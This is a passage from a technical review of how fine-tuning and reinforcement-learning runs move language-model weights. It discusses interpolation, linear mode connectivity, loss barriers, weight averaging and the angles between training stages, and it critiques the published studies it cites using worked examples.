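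In another experiment, they took the difference between the two models, set a random half of its entries to zero, doubled the others, and added the result to the starting model. The resulting model almost completely lost its command of language. Each entry of the difference was off by exactly its own size, in a random direction, so the new model was as far from the fine-tuned model as the starting model is. Moving the same distance along the straight line is harmless, so the good results there don't simply reflect a model that tolerates any change of this size.

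Lan and colleagues suggest that merging is like sampling checkpoints from the training path that turns a direct model into a thinking one. This can be true only if such a path exists, and it doesn't if developers trained both models separately from a common base. In that case, if a and b are the displacements of the direct and thinking models from the base, the midpoint between the models is (a + b)/2. A checkpoint halfway from the base to the thinking model would be near b/2 and would contain none of a.

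*The CoT Encyclopedia* (2025) has the same problem. It merges a model trained on multiple-choice questions with one trained on free-form questions. The mix of reasoning strategies shifts with the merging ratio, and on one benchmark several strategies change places near 50%. This is good evidence that interpolation can blend two behaviours, but the models come from two different runs, so their midpoint isn't a stage of either one.

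*System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) argues that because an instruct model and a thinking model come from the same pretrained model, the loss of any mixture of the two can exceed that of the worse one by only a small margin. A common origin can't guarantee this by itself, since Frankle found barriers between early checkpoints and final networks from the same run. The argument needs a further condition, such as a limit on how far training has moved the weights.

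Interpolated models can at least write solutions good enough to train another model. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) trains a student on solutions written by mixtures of a reasoning model and an instruct model. It keeps only the complete and correct solutions, so the training set reflects the mixtures' best output rather than their usual output.

### Interpolated models in place of missing checkpoints

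Huang and colleagues interpolate between the starting and final weights of a single run. Their method estimates the composition of a fine-tuning set, and its errors were smaller when it used points on this straight line instead of real checkpoints. This was also true for GPT-2, where the mean error was 0.104 for the line and 0.121 for the real path.

The method's calculation suggests why. At each point, it measures how strongly each data category's gradient points towards the final model. The direction to the final model is constant along the chord, but on a real path it keeps changing and is mostly noise near the end. In the 500-step example from the section on measurement, the last five steps contain 0.5 units of drift and 2.2 units of noise. The interpolated points may therefore be more useful because they differ from real checkpoints.

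Huang and colleagues also tested a third set of points, using spherical interpolation, which follows an arc instead of a chord. If fine-tuning turns the weight vector by 0.05 radians, for example, the arc and the chord are never more than 0.6% of the chord's length apart. Yet on BERT, the mean error for the arc was 0.130, almost three times the chord's and well above the real path's. Because such small differences in position can change the error this much, accuracy can't be used to judge which points are closest to the real path.

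Interpolated models should also generally be less noisy than checkpoints. If a run consists of steady drift plus independent noise at each step, a checkpoint at fraction α of the run has √α times as much noise as the final model, while the point at fraction α along the straight line has only α times as much. Halfway along, the interpolated model has the same amount of drift as the checkpoint but 71% as much noise, so it could easily have a lower loss than any model the run produced at that stage.

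Huang and colleagues tested only BERT and GPT-2, each fine-tuned in a single stage. They leave open whether interpolation can substitute for the training history of a modern language model, which is trained in several stages with different objectives.

### What a matching test would need

An interpolated model could substitute for a checkpoint only if the loss, the outputs and the order in which skills appear all matched. Matching the loss alone is easy. In the bowl example, the real run at t = 10 has 41% of its loss left. It has covered all of the distance in the steep direction and 10% in the shallow one. The point on the straight line with the same loss has covered 36% of the distance in both directions. If each direction were a skill, the real model would have fully learned one and barely started on the other, while the interpolated model would have partly learned both.

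A behaviour can also appear during fine-tuning and disappear before the end. Interpolating between the starting and final weights can miss this temporary behaviour entirely, even if the interpolation closely matches the rest of the run. For example, a weight that goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0 is 0 at every point on the straight line.

The released RLVR checkpoints of Olmo 3's 7B Think model would make a good test case. For each checkpoint, researchers could look for a point with the same average reward on the straight line between start and finish, interpolating every weight, including those in the embeddings and output layer. If no point had the same reward, substituting a point on the line for the checkpoint would already have failed.

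Researchers could then have both models assign probabilities to the same set of answers and calculate the KL divergence between the two distributions. They would need a baseline to interpret the result, because even two good runs differ. The best baseline would be the divergence between checkpoints at the same step of two runs that differ only in their random seed. Without a second run, the divergence between neighbouring checkpoints would give a rough idea of scale.

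For each problem, researchers could record the first checkpoint during fine-tuning, and the first point on the straight line, at which the model solves it in more than half of its attempts. A rank correlation between the two lists would show whether the line reproduces the order in which the model learned skills. Problems that the model solves at both ends of the line, or at neither, would need separate analysis, because temporary losses and gains would appear there.

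Such a test could easily give a mixed result. If rewards and outputs agreed but the order of skills didn't, interpolated models would still be useful for choosing a compromise between the two endpoints, but they would be misleading about when a model picked up a particular behaviour.

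## When separate fine-tuning runs are linearly connected

When two fine-tuning runs start from the same pretrained model, every model on the straight line between their endpoints usually performs well. Researchers call this linear mode connectivity. It is the main reason averaging the weights of several fine-tuned models works, but it doesn't show that any of the runs followed a straight path. In the clearest example, one of the two connected runs was almost a pure random walk, and the other moved at right angles to it.

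### How to calculate a loss barrier

For two models with weights θ_A and θ_B, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, give the standard definition of the loss barrier:

B = max [L((1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B) − (1 − α)L(θ_A) − αL(θ_B)],

where L is the loss and the maximum is over all α from 0 to 1. Here is an example with made-up losses.

| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
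|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the chord | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Straight-line average of the two ends | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Difference | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

The barrier is 0.6. If it were zero, the midpoint loss would be at most the average of the two endpoint losses, but it could still be higher than the better model's loss.

Some papers instead subtract the mean of the two end losses from the highest loss on the chord. *BUMP* (2026) uses this second formula for models with about the same loss. When the end losses differ, the formula can give a positive barrier where there is none. If the loss rose evenly from 1.0 to 1.4, the first formula would give 0 and the second would give 0.2.

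### Splitting one run into two

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, asked how early in training a network's final region is settled. They trained an image classifier for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different data order and different random distortions of the images. They tested 30 evenly spaced models on the straight line between the two trained copies, and counted the copies as connected if the error rate rose by less than 2 percentage points.

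Copies split from the run at the very start had identical starting weights, yet in every network except the smallest, the error on the chord between them rose to the level of random guessing. Later splits gave smaller barriers. The copies were linearly connected if the split came after 1.5% of training for VGG-16, 3% for ResNet-20, 16% for Inception-v3 and 20% for ResNet-50.

Copies that split later also have less time to move apart, which could explain the result. To check this, Frankle and colleagues trained the copies of the two smaller networks for a full-length run after each split, restarting the learning-rate schedule. The barriers were the same as before, so they depend on the state of the network at the split rather than on how long the copies train afterward.

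Singh, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, found that copies that split later also end up at a smaller angle to each other. If both copies have reached a minimum, they estimate the height of the barrier at each point on the chord as

½α(1 − α) · δᵀ(αH_A + (1 − α)H_B)δ,

where δ = θ_B − θ_A, and H_A and H_B are the Hessians at the two ends. A long chord can therefore have almost no barrier if it runs along flat directions. The estimate is only rough. For their toy loss (w + 1)²(w − 1)², which has minima at −1 and 1, it gives a barrier of 4, while the real barrier is 1.

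*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the splitting experiment and found that, for late splits, the curvature varied more than the loss along the straight line between the connected copies.

### Why the order of hidden units matters

A barrier between two independently trained networks may only mean that they store the same features in different places. Consider a network with two hidden units that computes

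f(x) = a₁·max(0, b₁x) + a₂·max(0, b₂x).

If a₁ = a₂ = 1, b₁ = 1 and b₂ = −1, the output is the absolute value of x. Swapping the two units gives b₁ = −1 and b₂ = 1, and the output is the same. But halfway between these two networks, b₁ and b₂ are both zero, so the output is always zero. The straight line between the networks therefore has a high barrier, even though both compute the same function. If we swap the units of one network back, the two networks become identical and the barrier disappears.

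A layer with 1,000 hidden units has about 10²⁵⁶⁷ possible orders. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual random starting weights and training methods make no order more likely than another, so independent runs generally end up with different ones. Matching algorithms try to reorder one network's units to resemble the other's before interpolating. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) found that the average of two sufficiently wide networks performs as well as the originals without any reordering.

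Transformers have further symmetries. Each attention head compares tokens using the product of a query matrix and a key matrix, so multiplying one by an invertible matrix and the other by the matching inverse changes the weights but not the output. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) therefore matches these continuous symmetries as well when it compares independently trained models. Tran and colleagues show that rotary position encoding, which most current language models use, places a rotation between the two matrices and so greatly reduces the set of invertible matrices that leave the output unchanged.

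Fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model mostly keep their hidden units aligned, because pretraining has already given each unit a role and fine-tuning usually changes the weights too little to reassign it. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) therefore skips alignment for models with a common base. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) shows how much the starting point matters. Averaging the weights of independently pretrained language models gave scores close to random guessing, while averaging the weights of models after continued pretraining did slightly better than ensembling, which combines the models' outputs.

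### Shared basins and separate clusters

The first detailed evidence on fine-tuning came from image classifiers. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on photographs, clip art, quick drawings and chest X-rays. They generally found no barrier between two fine-tuning runs on the same data. Two networks trained from random weights did have a barrier between them, even when both started from the same random weights. They concluded that pretraining leads later runs into the same basin, a low-loss region that contains the straight line between any two of its points.

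The distances also show how different the connected runs were. If two runs start from the same weights, each move a distance a, and end a distance c apart, the cosine between their displacements is 1 − c²/(2a²).

| Training images | Pretrained to fine-tuned model | Between two fine-tuned models | Angle between the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 165 | 193 | 72° |
| Clip art | 157 | 178 | 69° |
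| Quick drawings | 195 | 219 | 68° |
| Chest X-rays | 237 | 200 | 50° |

Runs with the same data and starting weights had a clear common direction, but in three of the four cases their paths were about 70° apart, assuming both runs in a pair moved equally far. Distance alone doesn't explain why the fine-tuned networks had no barrier between them. On the chest X-rays, the networks trained from random weights were only 28% farther apart than the fine-tuned ones, yet they had a barrier.

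Fine-tuned text classifiers were less uniform. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal et al., 2022) studied many fine-tuned copies of BERT that differed only in their random seed. One task was to decide whether one sentence implies another. All the copies did about equally well on ordinary test data, but some relied on a shortcut, treating sentences with the same words as if they had the same meaning. These models classified "The dog was scared by the cat" as following from "The dog scared the cat".

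Juneja and colleagues compared the five copies that relied most on this shortcut with the five that relied on it least. Chords between copies in the same group were largely free of barriers, but chords between the two groups had large ones, even on the ordinary test data. The full set of models formed two clusters, and models in the larger one were more sensitive to syntax. Models fine-tuned on a second task, recognizing duplicate questions, also formed clusters that differed in how they handled word order. During training, models near the boundary between clusters sometimes moved into the larger one, while those near the centre of a cluster became more firmly part of it.

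The clusters were identified using the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any part of the chord and so a stricter measure than the loss barrier. Suppose the losses at five evenly spaced points are 1.0, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4 and 1.0. The loss barrier is zero because no point has a higher loss than the ends, but the convexity gap is 0.4 because the loss rises from 0.4 to 0.8 between the two lowest points.

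These runs started from the same weights except in the output layer. BERT needs a new output layer for each classification task, and the seed determined both that layer's random starting values and the order of the data. A generative language model starts fine-tuning with its pretrained output layer, which removes one possible cause of separate clusters.

### How small a change can separate two runs

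Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed all random differences in training. They copied a network partway through a run, changed one copy's weights slightly, and trained both copies on exactly the same batches. Any barrier between the trained copies must therefore have come from that change.

For ResNet-20 trained from random weights, changing a single weight at the start was enough to produce a barrier between two copies. The same change had much less effect after only 0.5% of training. Halfway through, only very large changes, about 10% of the size of the network's initial weights, produced a barrier. Reordering hidden units didn't lower these barriers, so the copies had probably learned different functions, though better matching methods might still find an order that lowers them.

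Pretrained networks were far more stable. Longer pretraining made fine-tuning more stable for image classifiers, as the splitting experiment would suggest, but not always for language models. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT from checkpoints after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining, and on two of the five tasks the last checkpoint led to the largest barriers. In some cases, longer pretraining also made OLMo, a generative language model, less stable when fine-tuned on grade-school mathematics. They suggest that a model can become so specialized to its pretraining data that small changes disrupt it more easily, but they didn't test this.

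In all these settings, earlier and larger changes during fine-tuning led to larger barriers. In the image classifiers, the distance between two copies was closely related to the barrier between them, but in the fine-tuned language models the two had little or no correlation. The distance between two fine-tuned language models therefore isn't enough to predict whether averaging them is safe.

### Averaging several runs

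Averaging is a practical test of connectivity, because the average of two models is the midpoint of their chord. For m models, it is

θ = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_m)/m.

In 2022, Wortsman and colleagues called the weight average of several fine-tuned models a "model soup". *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) notes that soups work best with many diverse models, which takes a lot of compute at large scale.

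If the runs share a drift but have independent noise, averaging their weights keeps the drift and reduces the noise. In the 500-step example from the section on measurement, each run has 50 units of drift and 22.2 of noise. The average of four runs would have 50 units of drift and 11.1 of noise. Averaging improves the model only if the noise was harmful. If the noise lies mostly in directions that don't affect the output, the average will perform about the same as the separate runs.

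*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) averaged the weights of three runs that used different data orders in a late stage of pretraining. On all six data mixtures tested, the average matched or beat the best single run, and the released 7-billion-weight model is such an average. *Limite 1B* (2026) trained three runs from one checkpoint on about 6 billion tokens, varying the data order and learning rate. Their average beat each of them on competition mathematics. In *Trajectory Soup*, two branches of a 2-billion-weight model that differed only in data order scored 49.49 and 49.55, and the better of two mixtures of their weights scored 50.07.

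*Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) found neither a loss nor a measurable gain from averaging up to four fine-tuned text classifiers that differed only in their seeds, though its 743 test items were too few to detect a gain of about one percentage point. Two of the original models disagreed on 9.5% of decisions, while the average of two disagreed with each of its members on 5.2%, so the average behaved like a model roughly halfway between them.

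Averaging weights clearly failed in *Temporal Self-Distillation* (2026), which trained an 8-billion-weight video model five times with different seeds. The plain average of the five runs' weights scored 34.65% on a test of tracking changes in videos, compared with 36.88% for the best run. The best of five scores is partly luck, but the average also scored lower than the model did before training. Other ways of merging the runs reached 36.08% at most. A barrier could explain this, but confirming it would require measuring the loss along the chords.

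### Evolution strategies and GRPO

The studies so far compared runs that used the same training method. Hoy and colleagues compared GRPO with evolution strategies, which use no gradients. At each step, evolution strategies make N copies of the model, add different random noise to every weight of each copy, and measure the copies' rewards. The update is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + (a/N)(Z₁ε₁ + … + Z_Nε_N),

where a is the step size, ε_i is the noise in copy i, and Z_i is how many standard deviations that copy's reward was above the average. Copies that did better than average pull the model toward them, and the others push it away.

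Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained with either evolution strategies or GRPO on four tasks in sequence, using 200 training problems for each task. The first was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Its accuracy rose from 20.5% to 75.1% with 100 steps of evolution strategies and to 74.5% with GRPO.

If the rewards contained no information, evolution strategies would follow a random walk with an expected squared distance of a²TD/N after T steps, where D is the number of weights. With a = 0.00075, N = 30 and D = 4.02 billion, the expected distance after 100 steps is 86.8. The table compares this prediction with the measured distances from the starting model. A matrix's stable rank is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, so a rank-1 change has a stable rank of 1.

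| After training on | Evolution strategies, distance | Random-walk prediction | GRPO, distance | Cosine between the two | Stable ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 87.3 | 86.8 | 1.00 | 0.00010 | 1,100 and 60 |
| Mathematics | 122.8 | 122.8 | 1.15 | 0.00016 | 1,090 and 70 |
| Chemistry | 150.0 | 150.4 | 1.65 | 0.00022 | 1,084 and 89 |
| Yes/no reading questions | 173.0 | 173.7 | 1.84 | 0.00027 | 1,078 and 103 |

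The random-walk formula predicts every distance to within 1%, so almost all of the movement was noise, even though the model was learning the tasks throughout. According to Hoy and colleagues' analysis, at most about 8 billionths of the squared length of a step can lie along the gradient. In a separate run of 500 steps, the main exceptions were the small normalization weights, many of which moved quickly at first and then levelled off. The stable ranks also suggest noise, since pure noise in matrices of these shapes would have an average stable rank of just over 1,000.

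GRPO's changes were 87 to 107 times smaller and concentrated in far fewer directions. Its squared distance from the start levelled off after about 50 of 79 steps, but this is weak evidence about the shape of its path. Because the learning rate fell linearly to zero, even a driftless random walk would have reached 95% of its final squared distance by then.

The two displacements were almost exactly at right angles, but their cosines were 6 to 17 times the typical size for random directions in a space this large, so they shared a small component.

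### A chord without a barrier

Hoy and colleagues then tested three evenly spaced models between each pair of solutions. Accuracy changed smoothly, stayed close to or above a straight line between the two solutions' accuracies, and often matched or exceeded both. There was no sign of a barrier, though they tested only three points, compared with Frankle and colleagues' 30, and measured accuracy instead of loss. This result wasn't guaranteed, since *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) proves that in narrow networks, different optimizers can reach regions separated by a barrier.

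GRPO stayed so close to the starting model that the line from the evolution-strategies solution to the GRPO solution nearly follows the line back to that model. The midpoint contains half of each displacement. Its good performance suggests that half of each useful change, added together, is about as effective as either change in full, and that the large random part of the evolution-strategies displacement does little harm.

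Hoy and colleagues also moved the starting model different distances in the direction that each method's training had taken it. Accuracy rose quickly in GRPO's direction and dropped soon after the point where training had stopped. It rose much more gradually in the direction of evolution strategies. On tests unrelated to the training tasks, moving in that direction had about the same effect as moving in a random one.

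The drop just past GRPO's trained distance is consistent with the successful extrapolations described earlier. Those mostly extended a short displacement from early in a run, while this test extended the final displacement, which may already have been close to the best length.

Hoy and colleagues explain this with a loss that is curved in a few directions and flat in the rest. Both methods make progress in the curved directions, but only evolution strategies also move far in the flat ones. The straight line between their endpoints therefore runs almost entirely along flat directions, so the loss changes little along it even when it is long.

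The simplest version of this explanation, in which both methods reach the same optimum in the curved directions and GRPO moves in no others, doesn't fit the cosines. The evolution strategies displacement would then include the whole GRPO displacement plus noise. After Countdown, the cosine between the two displacements would be the ratio of their lengths, 1.00/87.3, or about 0.011, which is over 100 times the measured value. Evolution strategies moved less than 1% as far as GRPO did in GRPO's direction.

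One possible reason is that most of GRPO's displacement was also unnecessary. If the useful change were exactly what the two methods shared, it would be only about 9% as long as GRPO's displacement. This would agree with Cai and colleagues' finding that a small part of the weight change can preserve nearly all the performance. The other possibility is that the two methods improved the model through different weight changes.

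### What connectivity allows

The evolution-strategies run is close to the least straight path possible without deliberate backtracking. If it moved like a random walk throughout, its checkpoint halfway through the Countdown training was about 43 units from the straight line between its start and end points, or 43 times GRPO's entire displacement. The absence of a loss barrier between the two solutions therefore can't be evidence that either run was straight or that both went the same way. It describes the loss around the two solutions, and many routes can lead into the same low-loss region.

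Whether two models can be averaged, though, depends on the region they end up in, however they got there. If there is no loss barrier on the straight line between them, their average has a loss no higher than the mean of their two losses. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason averaging works for models that start from the same pretrained weights.

Linear connections between pairs of models don't guarantee that the average of three or more will have low loss. Juneja and colleagues plotted the loss on planes through three models from the same cluster and found a small barrier in the middle of the triangle, even though the models were well connected along its edges. The average of the three models lies in that region, so its loss has to be measured separately.

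Linear connectivity also applies only to the quantity measured, so two solutions can be connected on the training tasks and still differ in what they have forgotten. After all four tasks, the model trained with evolution strategies had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while the GRPO model had risen to 78.3%.

Models along the line between two fine-tuned models can have the same score but solve different problems. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, separate reinforcement learning runs started from one supervised checkpoint but used stricter or looser limits on how slow a program could be. Between two of the 32-billion-weight models, the share of hard coding problems solved stayed nearly flat, while failures shifted from programs that were too slow to programs that gave wrong answers. On a longer line that also extended beyond both models, 24.4% of the problems were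 solvable at every point tested, 28.5% at none, and the other 47.2% only at some. Chance explains part of this variation, because each model had ten attempts per problem. But much of the change was real, since neighbouring models shared over 80% of their solved problems and the most distant ones only about 55%.

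## Changes of stage, long runs and larger models

A model's path usually turns by almost 90° when training moves from supervised fine-tuning to preference training or reinforcement learning. But the later stages are so short that the whole path from the base model to the finished one can still look almost perfectly straight. Few researchers have measured the paths of very long runs or very large models, so it is mostly unknown whether those bend too.

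### Why a new stage can turn the path

Developers usually post-train a model in several stages. They often follow SFT with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones, and then with RLVR. Each stage has its own loss and data. By the end of SFT, training has corrected the errors that SFT corrects fastest. The next stage computes its gradient from different errors, so that gradient need not point in the same direction as the SFT displacement.

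When several runs start from the same model, the choice of loss can strongly affect the direction in which the weights move. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) trained LoRA adapters for Qwen3-4B with eight different losses. Plain SFT, SFT without wrong answers and SFT with answers weighted by reward all moved in nearly the same direction, with cosines of about 0.97. DPO had a cosine of about 0.06 with each of them, an angle of 87°. A form of GRPO that learned from saved answers had a cosine of about 0.74 with them, or 42°.

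Changing only the data has a smaller effect. *PRISM* compared two data mixtures for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training. Both mixtures moved the weights about equally far, but in directions that were 59° apart in Granite-3.3 and 52° in Nemotron-H.

### Angles between successive stages

Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, measured the angle between the weight changes from SFT and those from later training in 12 published sequences of models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. They wrote each change in terms of the pretrained matrix's singular directions, left out the part that only rescales those directions, and took the median cosine over all matrices. The median was below 0.008 in every sequence. Compared with random directions, six of the 12 medians were significantly negative, three slightly positive and three indistinguishable from chance.

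The table shows how far each stage moved the weights, as a percentage of the length of the whole weight vector, and the average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Change in SFT | Change in later stages | Accuracy of base, SFT and final models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B (DPO, RLVR) | 7.3% | 0.2% | 5.0%, 8.6%, 11.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think (DPO, RLVR) | 24.8% | 0.2% | 7.3%, 61.1%, 68.2% |
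| Klear-Reasoner 8B (reinforcement learning) | 29.0% | 0.2% | 21.2%, 60.4%, 71.7% |
| MiMo 7B (reinforcement learning) | 18.9% | 0.3% | 9.6%, 65.6%, 69.1% |
| Eurus-2 7B (reinforcement learning) | 2.4% | 0.1% | 35.8%, 35.0%, 44.2% |
| Zephyr 7B (DPO) | 3.8% | 0.7% | 3.6%, 5.7%, 3.1% |

Olmo 3's path turns at a right angle after SFT, but the next step is so short that the turn barely affects measures of overall straightness. If we treat each stage as a straight segment, the path goes 24.8 units in the SFT direction and then 0.2 units perpendicular to it. Displacement over path length is 0.992, and the chord from the base model to the final one is less than half a degree from the SFT direction. Yet the perpendicular step produced 12% of the total gain in accuracy, and the corresponding step in Eurus-2 produced all of the gain.

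This also limits what interpolation can recover. Olmo 3's chord passes very close to the SFT checkpoint, but the closest point is more than 99.9% of the way to the final model, so it already contains almost all of the change from DPO and RLVR. No point on the chord has the full SFT change without the later change.

Qi and colleagues interpret the negative cosines as a partial reversal of SFT, but the reversal is tiny. With a cosine of −0.01, Olmo 3's later stages would have undone less than 0.01% of its SFT displacement.

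We also can't infer much about the useful part of each change from a cosine near zero. If a tenth of each change's length were useful and the rest were noise, the cosine would be only 0.01 even if the two useful parts pointed in exactly the same direction. A good control would continue SFT for as long as the later stage lasted. If the extra SFT also moved the weights at right angles to the earlier SFT, the change of stage wouldn't be responsible for the corner.

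The angle between the DPO and RLVR steps is still missing. Qi and colleagues measured both of OLMo 2's later checkpoints from the SFT model, treated Olmo 3's DPO and RLVR as one step, and didn't include Tülu 3. The checkpoints between stages are public for all three models, so anyone with enough storage could calculate these angles.

### A suspicious exception

Qi and colleagues also compared runs that started from the same model rather than from each other. Most cosines were between 0.003 and 0.146, but an SFT version and a GRPO version of Qwen3-14B had a cosine of 0.98. They conclude that the choice of algorithm has almost no effect on direction when data and compute match.

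The lengths of the displacements suggest another explanation. The GRPO version had apparently moved by 8.25%, while four other runs that applied reinforcement learning for mathematics directly to a base model had moved by only 0.1% to 0.5%. The SFT version had moved by 8.4%. If the SFT displacement were the GRPO displacement plus a short part at right angles to it, the cosine between the two would be 8.25/8.4, or 0.98, which matches the measured value.

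The two displacements would look nearly identical, whatever the training had done, if both runs had started from a different checkpoint than the one Qi and colleagues subtracted. Both would then contain the same large offset. Repeating the calculation with Qwen3-14B-Base as the starting point would test this.

### Four tasks in a row

In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics, then on using a search engine, then on customer service for an online shop, and finally on following instructions. Every stage used reinforcement learning, and the search and shop stages began with SFT to teach the model how to call tools. The weight changes from reinforcement learning alone were almost exactly at right angles to one another, with cosines of at most 0.004 in absolute value.

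The displacements from the base model look very different, because each includes the changes from all the earlier stages. The displacements after the shop and instruction stages had a cosine of 0.98 with each other. The displacement after mathematics had a cosine of 0.22 with the one after search, but only 0.08 with the one after the shop stage.

If the complete stages, including SFT, were also at right angles, the cosine between two displacements from the base model would be the length of the earlier one divided by the length of the later one. The cosine between the mathematics and shop displacements would then be the product of the cosines for mathematics and search (0.22) and for search and shop (0.57), which is 0.13. The measured value was 0.08, so either the later stages partly undid the mathematics displacement, or the two tool-using stages had a direction in common.

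Earlier skills declined even though the stages changed the weights at right angles to each other. During the shop stage, accuracy fell from 23.3% to 6.0% on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition and from 45.2% to 14.6% on search questions. The instruction stage then barely changed the overall direction but brought the search score back to 33.5%. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) found a similar geometry in reasoning adapters, where a later stage's change had a cosine of −0.02 to −0.06 with the change from the original reasoning training. It concludes that later training doesn't simply undo what came before.

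### Merging models trained with RLVR

Some researchers attribute failures in merging to weight changes that are nearly at right angles to each other. In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) averaged pairs of published models that had started from the same checkpoint. Layer by layer, the weight changes of two RLVR models were nearly at right angles. They argue that each run finds its own sparse shortcut, and that averaging two shortcuts breaks both. The table gives accuracy on MATH.

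| Pair | Starting model | The two models | Their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, RLVR, first pair | 71.5% | 72.5% and 80.1% | 63.0% |
| 7B, RLVR, second pair | 71.5% | 72.5% and 77.6% | 63.3% |
| 7B, RLVR, third pair | 71.5% | 80.1% and 77.6% | 60.8% |
| 7B, SFT | 71.5% | 71.5% and 45.5% | 71.9% |
| 1.5B, RLVR, first pair | 33.9% | 52.8% and 67.5% | 47.3% |
| 1.5B, SFT | 33.9% | 40.8% and 57.2% | 45.3% |

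In the 7-billion-weight RLVR results, each of the two changes improved the starting model, but adding half of each together made it worse. Right angles alone can't explain this, because the evolution-strategies and GRPO solutions in the previous section were also at right angles and their midpoint worked well. Opposing changes to the same weights are also a poor explanation. In one 1.5-billion-weight pair, only 0.56% of the weights had moved in opposite directions, but the average still scored below both models on both benchmarks.

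The contrast with SFT is also weaker than it first appears. At 7 billion weights, the SFT average scored 13.4 points above the mean of its two parents, but only 0.4 points above the better parent. At 1.5 billion weights, the SFT average scored 3.7 points below the mean of its parents. Right angles are not unique to RLVR either, since the one pair of SFT models that Qi and colleagues compared had a cosine of 0.022, within their range for pairs trained with reinforcement learning.

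The study's scores may also be unreliable. One coding model solved 57.3% of MATH's competition problems but only 4.8% of GSM8K's grade-school problems, which suggests that the scoring program often failed to find the model's answers. Two different averaged models with 1.5 billion weights also have identical scores on both benchmarks, to two decimal places. Measuring the loss along the chords would not require extracting answers, and it would show whether there is a barrier.

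*ACLArena* tested a different average, which weighted the base model and the four stage checkpoints equally. Each checkpoint includes the changes from earlier stages, so this average keeps 80% of the mathematics displacement, 60% of the search displacement, 40% of the shop displacement and 20% of the instruction displacement. It scored 10.6% on AIME, compared with 25.8% right after the mathematics stage, and 67.8% on instruction following, compared with 84.8% after the final stage. The average therefore didn't keep most of the benefit of the mathematics stage despite keeping 80% of its displacement, while 20% of the instruction displacement was enough for a large benefit.

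Other methods try to remove the parts of a weight update that don't help. In *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging*, Zhilong Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep only a compact part of each reinforcement learning update, defined by the base model's singular directions. This part needed as few as 0.58% as many numbers as the model has weights, and it preserved over 99% of performance. Models merged after this filtering beat the best single-domain expert. When they also applied the filter to a 32-billion-weight model trained jointly on mathematics, code, instructions and chat, its coding improved.

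These results suggest that the surplus movement causes the damage in merging. This fits Cai and colleagues' finding that a small part of the weight change accounts for most of the performance. If so, the angle between two complete displacements is a poor guide to whether the models can be merged, because it mostly measures surplus movement.

### Long runs

Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, make the most direct claim that a fine-tuning path is curved. They fine-tuned π0, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, on about 45 demonstrations of putting mugs on plates. They calculated the net update over every 100 steps, and the cosine between consecutive updates, for four learning rates. No cosine was close to 1, so they called the path "highly non-linear".

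That conclusion doesn't follow, because two such updates can have a cosine of only 0.5 even when the run ends close to where steady drift alone would have taken it, as in the worked example from the section on measurement. Comparing updates from further apart in training would be more informative. With steady drift and independent noise, the cosine is the same however far apart the updates are. On a bending path it falls as the gap grows, and in a random walk without drift it is near zero for all but the closest pairs.

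Yadav and colleagues add that a straight path would have only one nonzero singular value, while theirs had many, but any noise would make the others nonzero. Their PCA plots are more suggestive, with updates that oscillated at low learning rates and bent steadily to one side at higher ones. The bending could be real curvature, although they didn't compare it with a random walk.

Their robots also performed differently with models from the chord than with models from the path. For wiping a whiteboard in unfamiliar settings, models interpolated between the start and end of training scored close to 80%, while ordinary fine-tuning methods averaged 30% to 50% across two real-robot tasks. This shows that chord models can be better than fine-tuned ones, but it doesn't show that the path bends. Interpolated models could also do better because they have less accumulated noise and have adapted less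 closely to a few demonstrations.

Longer runs would be a good test of the two main explanations for RLVR's high R² values, steady drift and a slow bend. Steady drift grows faster than noise, so under the first explanation longer runs should look straighter. If drift is twice the noise after 1,200 steps, it would be 5.9 times the noise after the 10,400 steps that DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for, and the cosine between the first and second halves of the run would rise from 0.67 to 0.95. With a slow bend, the halves would instead diverge further as the run continued. *PRISM* measured slowing over 960 steps, which is a reason to doubt that the drift stays constant.

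The loss also changes during some long runs. Many reinforcement learning methods add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy of the starting model. In their work on prolonged reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues (2025) periodically replace the reference with a recent copy of the model being trained. Each replacement removes the pull towards the old reference, so the weights should move faster and then slow down again. Their path would also change direction if the pull had restricted movement in some directions more than others.

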